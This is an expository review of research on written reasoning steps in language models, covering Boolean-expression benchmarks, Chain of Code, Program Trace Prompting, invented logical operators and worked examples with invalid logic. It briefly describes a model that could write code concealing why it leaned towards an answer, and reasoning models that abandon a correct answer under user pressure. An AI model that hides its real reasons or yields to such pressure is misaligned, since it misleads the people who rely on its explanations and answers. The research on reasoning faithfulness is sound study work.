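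Three extra operators are a modest test of that, and there are also theoretical reasons to doubt that the skill would extend to expressions of any length. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that write steps, have a finite vocabulary and use standard position encodings. In their model of learning, such a transformer can learn a problem from short examples and then succeed at every length only if the problem is in TC⁰. Evaluating Boolean formulas is not in TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Training on short formulas may therefore never lead to weights that work for long ones, even if such weights exist.

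In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained the steps to imitate. Reasoning models often learn instead through reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. It is not obvious why this should produce sensible steps, since the steps themselves are not rewarded. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) works out one case mathematically.

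Their task uses two separate chains of points. The prompt lists the links of both chains in no particular order and gives a starting point, and the model has to name the last point of the chain that contains it. If the links are A→B, B→C, X→Y and Y→Z and the start is A, the answer is C. The model may write other points before answering, and the first end point it writes counts as its answer. A correct answer earns a reward. Assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this reliably in one pass for long chains. With steps, a single layer is enough, because each step only requires finding the link that leaves the current point and writing the point it leads to.

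A model can earn the reward without following the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe one that mostly steps backwards, occasionally forwards and almost never across to the other chain. It wanders for a very long time but nearly always ends at the right point. They prove that training nevertheless leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link, provided that enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then learns in a reasonable time, and the skill carries over to starting points farther away than those in its training examples. Without examples that start near the end, its behaviour remains practically unchanged even after training time exponential in the length of the chain.

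An untrained model moves almost at random. If it is one link from the end, a correct move earns the reward immediately and training can reinforce it, but from a hundred links away, one correct move hardly changes the chance of ending at the right point, so the reward carries almost no information about that move. The equivalent for Boolean expressions would be to include many very short ones in training, although Ran-Milo and colleagues did not analyse that task.

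In this setting the steps do cause the answer, because a single-layer model cannot find the end of a long chain without them. But if a large model can evaluate a short Boolean expression in one pass, it earns the full reward whether or not it uses the steps it writes, so rewarding the final answer does not train it to rely on them.

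## A harder Boolean task and the use of code

For BBEH, the 2025 successor to BBH, Kazemi and colleagues needed a Boolean task that the best models couldn't already solve. Making the expressions longer didn't lower accuracy, because the model solved them by writing a single line of code in the programming language Python. Python uses the same words as the task (True, False, "and", "or", "not") and the same order of operations, so turning an expression into code takes little more than copying it.

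It is unclear whether an interpreter, the software that runs Python code, executed that line. If it did, the interpreter computed the value and the model only copied it. If not, the model produced the value itself, and the line doesn't show how because it contains no intermediate results.

An earlier experiment suggests that code helps little on this task unless something runs it. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 write a program for each Boolean expression in BBH. The model scored 90% when it had to state the program's output itself and 88% when it answered at once, a gap that means little on 250 questions. When Python ran the programs, the score was 100%.

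Kazemi and colleagues prevented the Python trick by replacing some of the Trues and Falses with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". An invented example is `not ( The capital of Canada is Ottawa ) or ( True and not False )`. Python can't evaluate an English sentence, so the model has to judge the statement and replace it with True before running the code. The new task also shows the model five expressions and asks which one is true.

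### Scores on the harder tasks

The table gives early-2025 scores on the new Boolean task. The last column applies the correction for guessing, with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.

| Model | Correct (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 | 44 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.0 | 59 |

The task has 200 questions, so GPT-4o's score is indistinguishable from guessing. The other two are reasoning models.

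Part of the drop in accuracy from BBH comes from the five-way format. Suppose a model judges each expression correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and picks at random among those it believes true (or among all five if it believes none is). It will answer about 75% of the questions correctly. By the same calculation, o3-mini's score of 67% corresponds to judging about 86% of single expressions correctly.

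For the whole suite, Kazemi and colleagues report a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score over the tasks. Even one very low score reduces it sharply. A model with 60% on 22 tasks and 1% on the last would have an ordinary average of 57.4% but a harmonic mean of only 16.8%. The best general-purpose model of early 2025 had a harmonic mean of 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. The best ordinary averages were 23.9% and 54.2%. The ordinary average is about 2.4 times the harmonic mean for the general-purpose models but only 1.2 times for the reasoning models, which suggests that the general-purpose models scored close to zero on some tasks.

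Scores have since risen a good deal. Google reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model. It reports 53.0% for a 12-billion-parameter version, about the same as the score of the best reasoning model of early 2025. These figures appear to be ordinary averages, because Google's 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B is close to the 18.8% ordinary average that Kazemi and colleagues found and far from the model's harmonic mean of 4.9%.

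The best models of 2026 can probably do better than 74.4%. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models across many tests, already placed Gemma 4 31B three points behind the similarly sized Qwen3.5 27B.

Reasoning models seem to have improved most on tasks with a definite procedure. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on both suites. When both models answered in ordinary text, QwQ-32B led by 47 points on BBEH's Temporal Sequences, 42 on Object Counting and about 31 on Dyck Languages and Word Sorting. It led by only 2 points on the sarcasm task and trailed by 6.5 on choosing captions for cartoons. A set of questions about sports does not fit the pattern, since QwQ-32B led there by 23.5 points. The two models also come from different developers and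 differ in more than their reasoning training.

Only the broad pattern in these results is reliable. Jiang and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, and some of their scores are hard to believe. On the new Boolean task, they report 59.5% for GPT-4o and 70.5% for the small Qwen2.5-7B, while Kazemi and colleagues measured 22.5% and 22.0%. Jiang and colleagues also report a lower score for QwQ-32B (57.0%) than for the small model. Lenient grading is one possible explanation.

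### Chain of Code

Li and colleagues wanted to use an interpreter's accuracy even on tasks that no ordinary program can solve, such as detecting sarcasm. In their method, Chain of Code, the model writes a program for the question and may call functions that don't exist, such as `is_sarcastic`. The software then tries to run the program in Python, one line at a time. If a line fails, the model reads the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and writes what the variables should contain after that line. Python then continues with those values.

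Li and colleagues illustrate this with three lines:

| Line | Worked out by | Value of `answer` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python | 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic('you don't say')` | the model | 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python | 2 |

The second line adds 1 because the model classifies the remark as sarcastic and Python counts True as 1. When the program ends, the software takes the value of `answer` as the final answer.

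With three worked examples per task, text-davinci-003 averaged 84% on BBH with Chain of Code, 72% with ordinary written steps and 55% with answer-only prompts. The improvement over ordinary steps came from the algorithmic tasks, where the average rose from 71% to 95%. On the natural-language tasks, both methods averaged 74%.

Writing the steps as code didn't help by itself. When the model had to simulate every line and write out the variables as it went, it averaged 63%, lower than with ordinary steps. On Multi-Step Arithmetic, running the programs in Python got every answer right, while the model got none right by simulating them and 48% right with ordinary steps. Python alone averaged only 48% across the suite because it failed on almost every task that needed a judgement about language.

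The 100% on Boolean Expressions is also weaker evidence of the model's ability than it seems. One program works for every question in that task, so the worked examples already contain it, and the model only has to insert the new expression. On tasks where one program works for every question and Python can run it, Chain of Code beat ordinary steps 100% to 61%. Where Python could run the code but each question needed its own program, the lead was much smaller, 89% to 84%.

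Li and colleagues also tried worked examples taken from other tasks, which show the model how to lay out code but not how to solve the problem. Chain of Code's average fell from 84% to 61%, while ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 55%. Much of the original score therefore depended on worked examples of the same kind of problem.

A stronger model depends less on the interpreter. GPT-4, with three worked examples from the same task, scored 91% with Chain of Code and 88% with ordinary steps. Without examples, it scored 82% when Python ran its code, 78% with ordinary steps and 75% when it simulated the code itself.

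### What running the code guarantees

Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary text with three formats that software can execute. One was Python. Another was input for Z3, a theorem prover, and the third was a list of variables and constraints for a solver to satisfy. The models saw no worked examples but had three rounds in which to repair code that failed. These are GPT-4o's results on the two Boolean tasks:

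| Format | BBH: correct (%) | BBEH: programs that ran (%) | BBEH: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100.0 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Z3 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Constraints | 76.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |

On the harder task, 110 of GPT-4o's 200 Python programs ran, and 103 answers were marked correct. GPT-4o's main difficulty was turning the mixture of English and logic into valid code, since the programs that ran usually gave the right answer. The doubts about grading apply to the number of correct answers here too, but not to the number of programs that ran.

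On other BBEH tasks, most of the programs ran but gave the wrong answer. In Object Counting, 98.5% of GPT-4o's Python programs ran, but only 14.0% of its answers were correct. In Temporal Sequences, 87.5% of the programs ran and 2.0% of the answers were correct. An interpreter runs a program without checking that it matches the question.

Across all 66 datasets, GPT-4o averaged 66.7% in ordinary text and 63.5% in Python, while QwQ-32B averaged 75.0% in text and 68.6% in Python. Code helps a lot on some problems but hurts on others.

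Running the code does guarantee that the program produces the answer. The interpreter doesn't read the model's activations or any conclusion the model may have reached beforehand. If someone changes a value that the final line depends on, the answer changes exactly as the code dictates. With ordinary written steps, an experimenter has to test whether the answer depends on them.

The guarantee doesn't cover why the model wrote that program. In the extreme case, a model could choose option B while processing the question and then write `answer = "B"`. The answer would still come from running the code, but the program wouldn't show how the model chose B.

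A longer program can hide the same thing better. Suppose a model leans towards option B because of something irrelevant in the prompt, and B is true only if Ottawa is not the capital of Canada. The model could write a program that evaluates all five expressions correctly, except that it sets the statement that Ottawa is the capital to False. A reader could catch the wrong value, but the program wouldn't show that the model chose it because it leaned towards B. On a question about sarcasm, where the reader can't look up the right value, even the mistake would be hard to spot.

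Another gap in Chain of Code is that the lines the model simulates may not show everything their results depend on. To evaluate `is_sarcastic('you don't say')`, for example, the model reads the whole question and everything computed so far, not just the remark in the brackets.

### Checking whether a step uses only its stated inputs

Cohen and Cohen developed a way to test for this kind of hidden dependence. Their method, Program Trace Prompting, makes the written steps look like the log of a running program, although the prompt contains no code and no interpreter runs anything. Each step has a name, inputs and an output. The log for a sentence saying that Santi Cazorla, a footballer, scored a touchdown would go like this:

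| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `sport_for` | Santi Cazorla | soccer |
| `sport_for` | scored a touchdown | NFL football and rugby |
| `consistent_sports` | soccer; NFL football and rugby | False |

The model writes all of this itself after seeing similar logs in the worked examples. Anthropic's Sonnet 3 averaged 86.4% on BBH this way, compared with 85.5% for ordinary steps. On Boolean Expressions, it scored 95.3% with the logs and 92.6% with ordinary steps. It did significantly worse with the logs on only two tasks, Geometric Shapes and Logical Deduction. Smaller open models had more trouble with the format and lost 9 to 13 points on a sample of six tasks.

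The format makes mistakes easier to locate. Cohen and Cohen read every log that led to a wrong answer in a sample from all 23 tasks. In 78% of these logs, they found a step with a clearly wrong output. In the others, each step looked right, but the model had chosen the wrong sequence of steps or copied a value from the wrong place. For example, it passed "rugby" to `consistent_sports` after an earlier step had returned "soccer".

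They call a step modular if its output depends only on its name and stated inputs. If *f* is the name, *x* the inputs and *y* the output, this means

P(*y* | *f*, *x*) = P(*y* | everything earlier in the log, together with *f* and *x*).

If every step is modular, the log accurately records what information went into each output, but it doesn't show how the model turned that information into the output.

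To show how wrong the log can be about what a step depends on, Cohen and Cohen removed the first input from `consistent_sports` in the worked examples, so the step had to compare two sports while naming only one. Accuracy went from 97.4% to 98.4%, when it should have collapsed if the step used only the input it listed. The model used the missing sport, which it could still read earlier in the log.

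They then forced the step to use only its single stated input by running it in a separate prompt and pasting the result back into the log. The pasted output agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time. Even so, the final accuracy was 97.4%, because the model often added another `consistent_sports` step and got the right result from that. The average log grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65.

Judged by final answers alone, the replacement appeared to make no difference, so Cohen and Cohen also compared the number of steps and the sequence of step names before and after each replacement. As a control, they cut some logs at the same point and had the model continue them without changing anything. If the logs also changed in the control, the test couldn't show whether the step was modular.

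In Boolean Expressions, the step that resolves the "nots" failed the test. Replacing its output with one produced in isolation significantly changed the sequence of step names, while the control did not. Final accuracy did not change significantly. The step's original output therefore seems to have depended on something outside its stated inputs.

This step was also the least accurate of the 16 that Cohen and Cohen could check automatically. Within full logs, its output was correct in only 77% of cases, while each of the other 15 steps was correct in at least 93%. The model still answered 95.3% of the test questions correctly. Some wrong outputs may have concerned parts of the expression that didn't affect its value, and the model may have corrected others later. Either way, the final score overstates the accuracy of the written derivation.

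Of the six other algorithmic steps tested, one was probably not modular and two showed no sign of a problem. The results for the remaining three were unclear because the control had also altered the logs.

On the natural-language tasks, Cohen and Cohen found only two steps that clearly failed, both in a task about spotting translation errors, and they conclude that such failures are rare there. That conclusion may be too generous, because their strict correction for running many tests reduces false alarms but also makes real but moderate effects easy to miss. Before the correction, five of the steps that passed showed a change in the sequence of step names at the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about one.

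## Boolean operators under unfamiliar names

The words "and", "or" and "not" appear in almost any large collection of text and code, often next to expressions with known values, so a model that evaluates `True and not False` correctly may be recalling a pattern instead of applying a rule. BBEH's harder Boolean task adds statements about the world but keeps the familiar operators, so it doesn't distinguish recall from rule use. In 2026, Rao and colleagues built the Novel Operator Test, which gives models operators with invented names and a table defining each one.

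### Nine operators

A truth table defines a two-input operator completely by listing its value for each of the four combinations of inputs. Four of the test's nine operators are familiar: AND, OR, XOR (True if exactly one input is True) and IF-THEN (False only if the first input is True and the second False). Another four, BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM, have invented names and different tables. The ninth, ZENT, has an invented name but the same table as XOR.

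Rao and colleagues print BLIF's table in full. For the other three they list how many Trues the table contains and whether the order of the inputs matters. That is enough to work out each table, since it has to differ from the familiar ones:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| BLIF | the first input is True and the second is False |
| TARN | both inputs are False |
| QUEX | the first input is True or the second is False |
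| DREM | the inputs are the same |
| ZENT | the inputs differ |

TARN and DREM are unfamiliar names for NOR and XNOR, operators used in circuit design that probably appeared in a model's training data. The test therefore measures transfer to less familiar operators rather than entirely new ones.

Each question chains one operator from left to right. The depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of times the operator applies. A published example of depth 2 sets A = True, B = False and C = True and asks for `(A BLIF B) BLIF C`:

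1. True BLIF False is True, because the first input is True and the second is False.
2. True BLIF True is False, because the second input is True.

The answer is False. A model that mistook BLIF for AND would also answer False, so one correct answer doesn't show that a model used the right table.

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 70B and two reasoning models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each score covers 50 questions on one operator at one depth, so one question is worth two percentage points. The standard prompt contained the truth table, the values and an instruction to answer with only True or False, but the models often wrote out steps anyway.

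### Transfer to the new tables

At depth 5, most of the models did about as well with the new tables as with the familiar ones. The first two columns are averages over four operators each.

| Model | Familiar operators (%) | New tables (%) | ZENT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 96 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| QwQ-32B | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5 | 87.5 | 96 |

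QwQ-32B's gap comes almost entirely from DREM, on which it scored 78%. Llama's gap grew from 11 points at depth 5 to 28 points at depths 8 and 9, and its score on QUEX fell to 40% at depth 9. GPT-4o and o3-mini stayed at 99% or above on the deeper chains.

Llama scored between 92% and 100% on ZENT, which is also an invented name, but fell behind on the new truth tables. Rao and colleagues conclude that the new logic, not the unfamiliar names, causes the difficulty.

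The lengths of Llama's responses complicate this conclusion. At depth 9, its wrong answers on QUEX averaged 2 tokens and its right answers averaged 340. Llama seems to have applied the table well when it wrote out the steps and failed when it answered immediately. Something about QUEX made it skip the steps more often, which is a different weakness from being unable to follow an unfamiliar rule.

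Rao and colleagues also looked for signs that models replace a new operator with a familiar one. At depth 2, all 14 of Claude's wrong answers on DREM matched what AND would have given, and all 6 of Llama's matched OR. At depths 3 to 5, the errors matched XOR instead.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. At depth 2, a wrong "False" on DREM matches AND unless all three values are True, and a wrong "True" matches OR unless all three are False. The matches may show only that Claude leaned towards False and Llama towards True. At depths 3 and 5, a chain of DREMs always has the opposite value to the same chain of XORs, so every wrong answer automatically matches XOR.

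### The dip at depth 2

GPT-4o did worse on two-step chains than on five-step chains. It scored 100% on every operator at depth 1, then dropped sharply on several at depth 2 and mostly recovered at depth 3. These are its results at depth 2:

| Operator | Correct (%) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 100 | 1 |
| OR | 100 | 1 |
| XOR | 62 | 1 |
| IF-THEN | 62 | 1 |
| BLIF | 96 | 1 |
| TARN | 36 | 5 |
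| QUEX | 90 | 49 |
| DREM | 54 | 20 |
| ZENT | 82 | 52 |

XOR and ZENT have the same truth table, but GPT-4o scored 20 points higher when the operator was called ZENT. It answered the XOR questions in a single token but wrote an average of 52 tokens for ZENT. The familiar name seems to have led the model to answer quickly when it needed to work through the question.

On longer chains with new tables, GPT-4o did not follow the instruction to answer with only True or False. In a control experiment with 30 questions per condition, it wrote about 350 tokens for TARN at depth 5 and answered every question correctly. At depth 2, it wrote 8 tokens on average and scored 33%. When Rao and colleagues replaced the instruction with a request to show its reasoning, the score at depth 2 rose to 100%.

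They also tried a stricter prompt that made the model look up each step in the truth table and fill in the result before answering. This raised scores at depth 2 by as much as 62 points. Since an ordinary request for steps also fixed TARN, the table look-up format may not have mattered much. The gain is good evidence that GPT-4o needed written steps here, even though a two-step chain is far too short for limits on network depth to be the obstacle.

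Rao and colleagues argue that models have internalised the familiar operators and can retrieve their results in one token, while new ones require explicit reasoning. Their scores fit this poorly, since models answering in one token did badly on the familiar XOR and IF-THEN but well on the new BLIF.

The operators' truth tables offer a better explanation. A chain of ANDs is False if any value is False, and a chain of ORs is True if any value is True, so neither needs step-by-step evaluation. A two-step BLIF chain is True for only one of the eight possible combinations of inputs. XOR has no such shortcut, because changing any one value changes the result. At depth 2, always answering True on random inputs would score 62.5% on IF-THEN and 37.5% on TARN, almost exactly what GPT-4o scored.

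The results also depended on how Rao and colleagues presented the definitions. When they defined the four new operators in code instead of a table, GPT-4o's average rose from 72.5% to 93.5% at depth 2 but fell from 100% to 72% at depth 1. Both changes are larger than most of the gaps between familiar and unfamiliar operators.

In an early version of the experiment, Rao and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and at depth 5 GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR but only 44% on ZENT. The ZENT score was low because the model wrote longer derivations for the unfamiliar name, and the limit cut them off before the answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 100% on ZENT.

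### Correct steps and a wrong answer

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was high up to depth 6, fell at depth 7 and recovered at depth 8. It made 31 errors at depth 7: ten on ZENT, eight each on IF-THEN and DREM, and five on TARN. Rao and colleagues checked the derivations with a program and found all seven steps correct in all 31. Each derivation came out as True, but Claude's final answer was False.

A second run with a different random seed produced 34 errors, all of the same kind. To test whether repeating one operator caused the errors, Rao and colleagues also mixed operators within chains of depth 3, 5 and 7. Claude made 19 errors on these chains, and in 17 of them the steps were correct but the declared answer was wrong.

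They interpret this as Claude reasoning soundly but failing to output the result. They suggest that at depth 7 the derivation first becomes too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably, and that the model takes more care on longer chains. This explanation is hard to believe because the responses average about 350 tokens, the result is in the last step, and models routinely use information from much further back.

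Claude may also have given its answer before it wrote the steps. The standard prompt makes this plausible, because a model that has to answer with only True or False may begin with one of those words and then add a derivation. In that case the answer was a guess, and the correct derivation came too late to change it.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes this happening in another setting, a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The prompt also encouraged the model to lead with its conclusion. The model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the situation and correctly found that the car had to be driven there.

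Several of Rao and colleagues' results are consistent with the model guessing early. In all 31 errors, the model declared "False" when the right answer was True. A habit of guessing False would produce that pattern, whereas trouble reading off the last step should cause errors in both directions. None of these errors occurred in 300 questions when the prompt put a line for the final answer after the table look-ups.

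Two further results fit either explanation. Claude corrected all 31 errors in a self-correction test, which it could have done whether it had guessed early or misread its own conclusion. The errors also persisted when Rao and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. They take this as a sign of a structural property of generating text one token at a time, but a strong habit of guessing False would also persist.

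Neither explanation easily accounts for the recovery at depth 8. GPT-4o's dip at depth 2 may be a clue, since that model answered short chains immediately and wrote out the steps for longer ones. Claude may have made a similar switch around depth 7, from answering first to writing out the steps first. Scoring the last line of each derivation instead of the declared answer, and recording which came first, would show whether this is right.

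Rao and colleagues used BLIF and XOR as controls because Claude scored 100% on both at depth 7. But on random inputs, a BLIF chain of that depth is True for only one question in 256 on average. An error that affects only questions whose answer is True would rarely appear, so BLIF is a poor control unless the questions were balanced between True and False answers.

XOR is a better comparison for ZENT because the two have the same truth table, and the result weakens the claim that names make no difference. At depth 7, Claude made no errors on 50 XOR questions and ten on 50 ZENT questions. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. Rao and colleagues report no significant difference between the two names, but their figure matches the scores at depth 5, where Claude got 50 XOR questions and 48 ZENT questions right. At depth 7 the unfamiliar name seemed to matter, though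 it affected the declared answer and not the steps.

Rao and colleagues call these derivations faithful, in contrast to steps that omit the real cause of an answer, but "correct" would be a better word. Steps that lead to True can't accurately describe how the model arrived at False, whether the steps or the answer came first. They also don't look like a justification invented for an answer already given, because that would have ended in False. Claude seems to have carried out a real evaluation in the text, but its declared answer didn't depend on that evaluation.

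### Wrong answers from newer models

A model can also give a wrong answer after writing correct steps. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when a user keeps disputing a correct answer, reasoning models eventually give the user a wrong one, even though their chain of thought stays factually correct. An early guess therefore can't explain every case of correct steps with a wrong answer. User pressure is an obvious explanation in these conversations, but the Boolean questions have no equally obvious one.

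*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) recorded where answers appeared in the responses of 15 models, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question gave two numbers and a list of operations, such as adding the first two values, then subtracting the second from the result. The models had to carry out the operations and put the final number between answer tags.

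Accuracy on the first tagged answer averaged 63% for lists of 5 steps and 20% for lists of 95. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each dropped more than 55 points between those lengths. Part of the drop is probably due to harder arithmetic, because repeated multiplication quickly produces enormous numbers and the benchmark does not exclude infinite values. The values in a Boolean chain never grow, so these scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do on a long chain of BLIFs.

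Panda and colleagues list premature answers among the common failures. They also found that accuracy differed by only about 0.03 percentage points between scoring the first answer and accepting any tagged answer in the response, so a model that tagged a wrong answer almost never tagged the right one later. The model may still have written correct steps after a premature answer, because the comparison counts a correct value only if the model puts it between tags.

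### Familiar symbols with new meanings

In the Novel Operator Test, ZENT is a new name for familiar logic, while the other four operators have both new names and new logic. The test doesn't include a familiar name with changed logic, such as AND defined by OR's truth table. That would be a harder test of rule-following, because the model would have to override what it had learned about the word.

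Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran such a test with programs written in C*, a small language resembling C. They gave models a complete set of formal rules for what each symbol does. The models then had to work out a program's final variable values, identify which rules applied or write a full record of its execution.

In one version of the rules, familiar operators swap meanings. The symbol `+` subtracts, `-` adds, and `&&` (and) trades places with `||` (or), so `( true && false )` is true. In another version, the meanings stay the same but letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols. This resembles ZENT, except that the model has to learn roughly twenty new symbols at once.

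The 11 models scored up to 90% on final values under the ordinary rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the rules and used more complex programs. They conclude that models often rely on what symbols usually mean, even when given new rules. But these drops reflect both changes, so they don't show how much the new rules alone reduced accuracy. Median program length ranged from 19 lines for human-written programs to 794 for automatically generated ones, and programs that long are hard to follow under any rules.

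Even under one set of rules, only a handful of models recorded any long executions correctly, and the best did so 35% of the time.

Long outputs can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked the model only to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, to name the rule it broke. They made the faulty programs by inserting one of five errors, such as a division by zero or the use of an undeclared variable, into working ones.

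One example contains the expression `i / n` after the program has set `n` to zero, which is an error under the ordinary rules. Under the swapped rules, `/` means multiplication, so `i / n` would be harmless and `i * n` would divide by zero. A model that relied on the usual meanings would get both wrong.

Marinov and colleagues tested open coding models with and without written steps, and the models still did especially poorly under both altered sets of rules. Accuracy also fell on longer and more complex programs. They had replaced the Caucasian Albanian letters with symbols that each take one token, because the letters had split into several tokens and made the programs longer. The models still struggled, which suggests that the splitting wasn't the main obstacle.

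ZENT's good scores therefore don't show that models can handle new names in general. A model can easily look up one operator in a four-row table at every step, but a whole language of new symbols gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

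## Worked examples with invalid logic

Unlike a bare question and answer, a worked example with written steps adds text before the answer, which gives the model more forward passes. It also shows a layout to copy, identifies the relevant quantities and demonstrates a method. To find out which of these raises scores, researchers have corrupted one at a time and measured how much of the gain remained.

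### Removing parts of the steps

Wei and colleagues' controls with dots and with steps after the answer gave no clear gain on GSM8K. They also tried an equation alone and tested other tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA. MAWPS is a set of word problems easier than those in GSM8K. The sports task asks whether a sentence is plausible, and the coin task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it.

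| Before the answer | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Nothing (steps come after) | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
| Full steps | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 99.6 |

The equation gave about half the benefit of full steps on MAWPS and none on GSM8K, where finding the right equation is the hard part. In one GSM8K question, a player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote `(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6`, using the minutes instead of the points and getting the arithmetic wrong. With full steps, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then the correct total of 9.

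The dots are an imperfect control for computing time. Each row of dots was only as long as the equation, which is shorter than a derivation in words, so the model probably got fewer extra forward passes from the dots than from the full steps.

The wording of the steps also affects accuracy, even when the logic is sound. Three people each wrote steps for the same coin examples, and LaMDA scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4% with the three versions. A gap of a few points between valid and invalid steps could therefore come from the wording.

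### Changing the content, then the logic

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, kept the form of the steps and changed what they were about. In one version, abstract placeholders replaced the numbers, activities or dates, so that Shawn started with α toys. In the other, the content was concrete but odd, with fractions of a toy, a basketball player juggling paper cups, or dates after the year 3000. These are the results for PaLM 62B, a smaller version of PaLM:

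| Task | Answer only (%) | Original steps (%) | Placeholders (%) | Odd content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 79.7 |
| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 44.5 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 80.0 |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the exact symbols mostly don't matter. A follow-up by Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, suggests that the steps help a model understand what the task is more than how to solve it. The GSM8K results fit this well, and so does the odd version of the date task, where one example gives 31 April as the day after 30 April and the score barely changes.

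Placeholders removed more than half the gain on dates, and odd content removed more than half the gain on sports. When placeholders replaced both the player and the activity, the sports score fell to 53.0%, far below the score with answer-only prompting. The sports task is to decide whether the activity belongs to the player's sport, so those examples no longer contained the two things to compare.

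Most of these changes left the logic intact. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) instead used steps that did not logically lead to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid ones start with 42 − 32 = 10, continue with 10 + 35 = 45, and reach 39 by subtracting an unexplained 6.

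InstructGPT scored 15.4% on GSM8K with answer-only prompts, 48.5% with valid steps and 39.5% with invalid ones. Wang and colleagues describe this last score as more than 80% of the normal performance, but that ratio includes the questions InstructGPT could answer without steps. Invalid steps produced 73% of the improvement that valid steps gave over answer-only prompts on GSM8K, and 76% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts.

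Relevance and order seemed to matter more than validity. When Wang and colleagues jumbled the order of both the numbers and the wording, the score fell to 23.1%. When they replaced both with material from unrelated problems, it fell to 11.0%, below answer-only prompting. InstructGPT also wrote about unrelated things in 15 of the 20 responses they read.

But the unrelated examples also gave wrong answers, because their numbers no longer matched the question. The worked example about Leah, for instance, ended in 21 instead of 39. With unrelated wording but the original numbers and correct answers, InstructGPT scored 32.8%, so some of the collapse may come from wrong answers in the prompt.

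### The test on BBH

Critics objected that these experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rewrote the three worked examples for every BBH task, making the logic invalid but keeping the answers correct. They compared Codex's scores across three kinds of prompt: answers only, valid steps and invalid steps.

The invalid Boolean example evaluates `not ( ( not not True ) )` like this:

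| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| "English does not permit multiple negatives", so shorten the inner part | `not ( ( not True ) )` |
| Apply the same rule again | `not True` |
| Evaluate what is left | `False` |

A valid evaluation flips True three times and also ends at False. The invented rule reduces any run of "nots" to one, which works here only because three and one are both odd. For `not not True`, the rule gives False, but the correct answer is True. If Codex had adopted the rule, it would have made mistakes on questions with an even number of "nots" in a row, so its accuracy on those questions would be a good test of whether it adopted the rule.

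The invalid date example contains two errors that cancel out. The first is to infer from "tomorrow is 11/12/2019" that today is 11/12/2018. The second is to give 11/11/2018 as the date one year before that. The final answer is still correct because today is really 11/11/2019.

Averaged over all the tasks, prompts with valid steps scored highest, those with invalid steps scored almost as high, and answer-only prompts scored lowest. No kind of prompt was best on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues plot the averages and describe the gap in words, but don't give percentages. They conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the improvement, and that something else in the examples must be.

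While preparing the prompts, they also found mistakes in the steps that Suzgun's team had written for the original 2022 experiment:

- In Multi-Step Arithmetic, −41 × −3 turns into −61 × −3 partway through, and the result is still given as 123. The second product is actually 183.
- In Navigate, a walker takes seven steps right and arrives at (0, 7), when the correct position is (0, 0).
- In Web of Lies, the name Vina becomes "Vine" in the middle of an inference.

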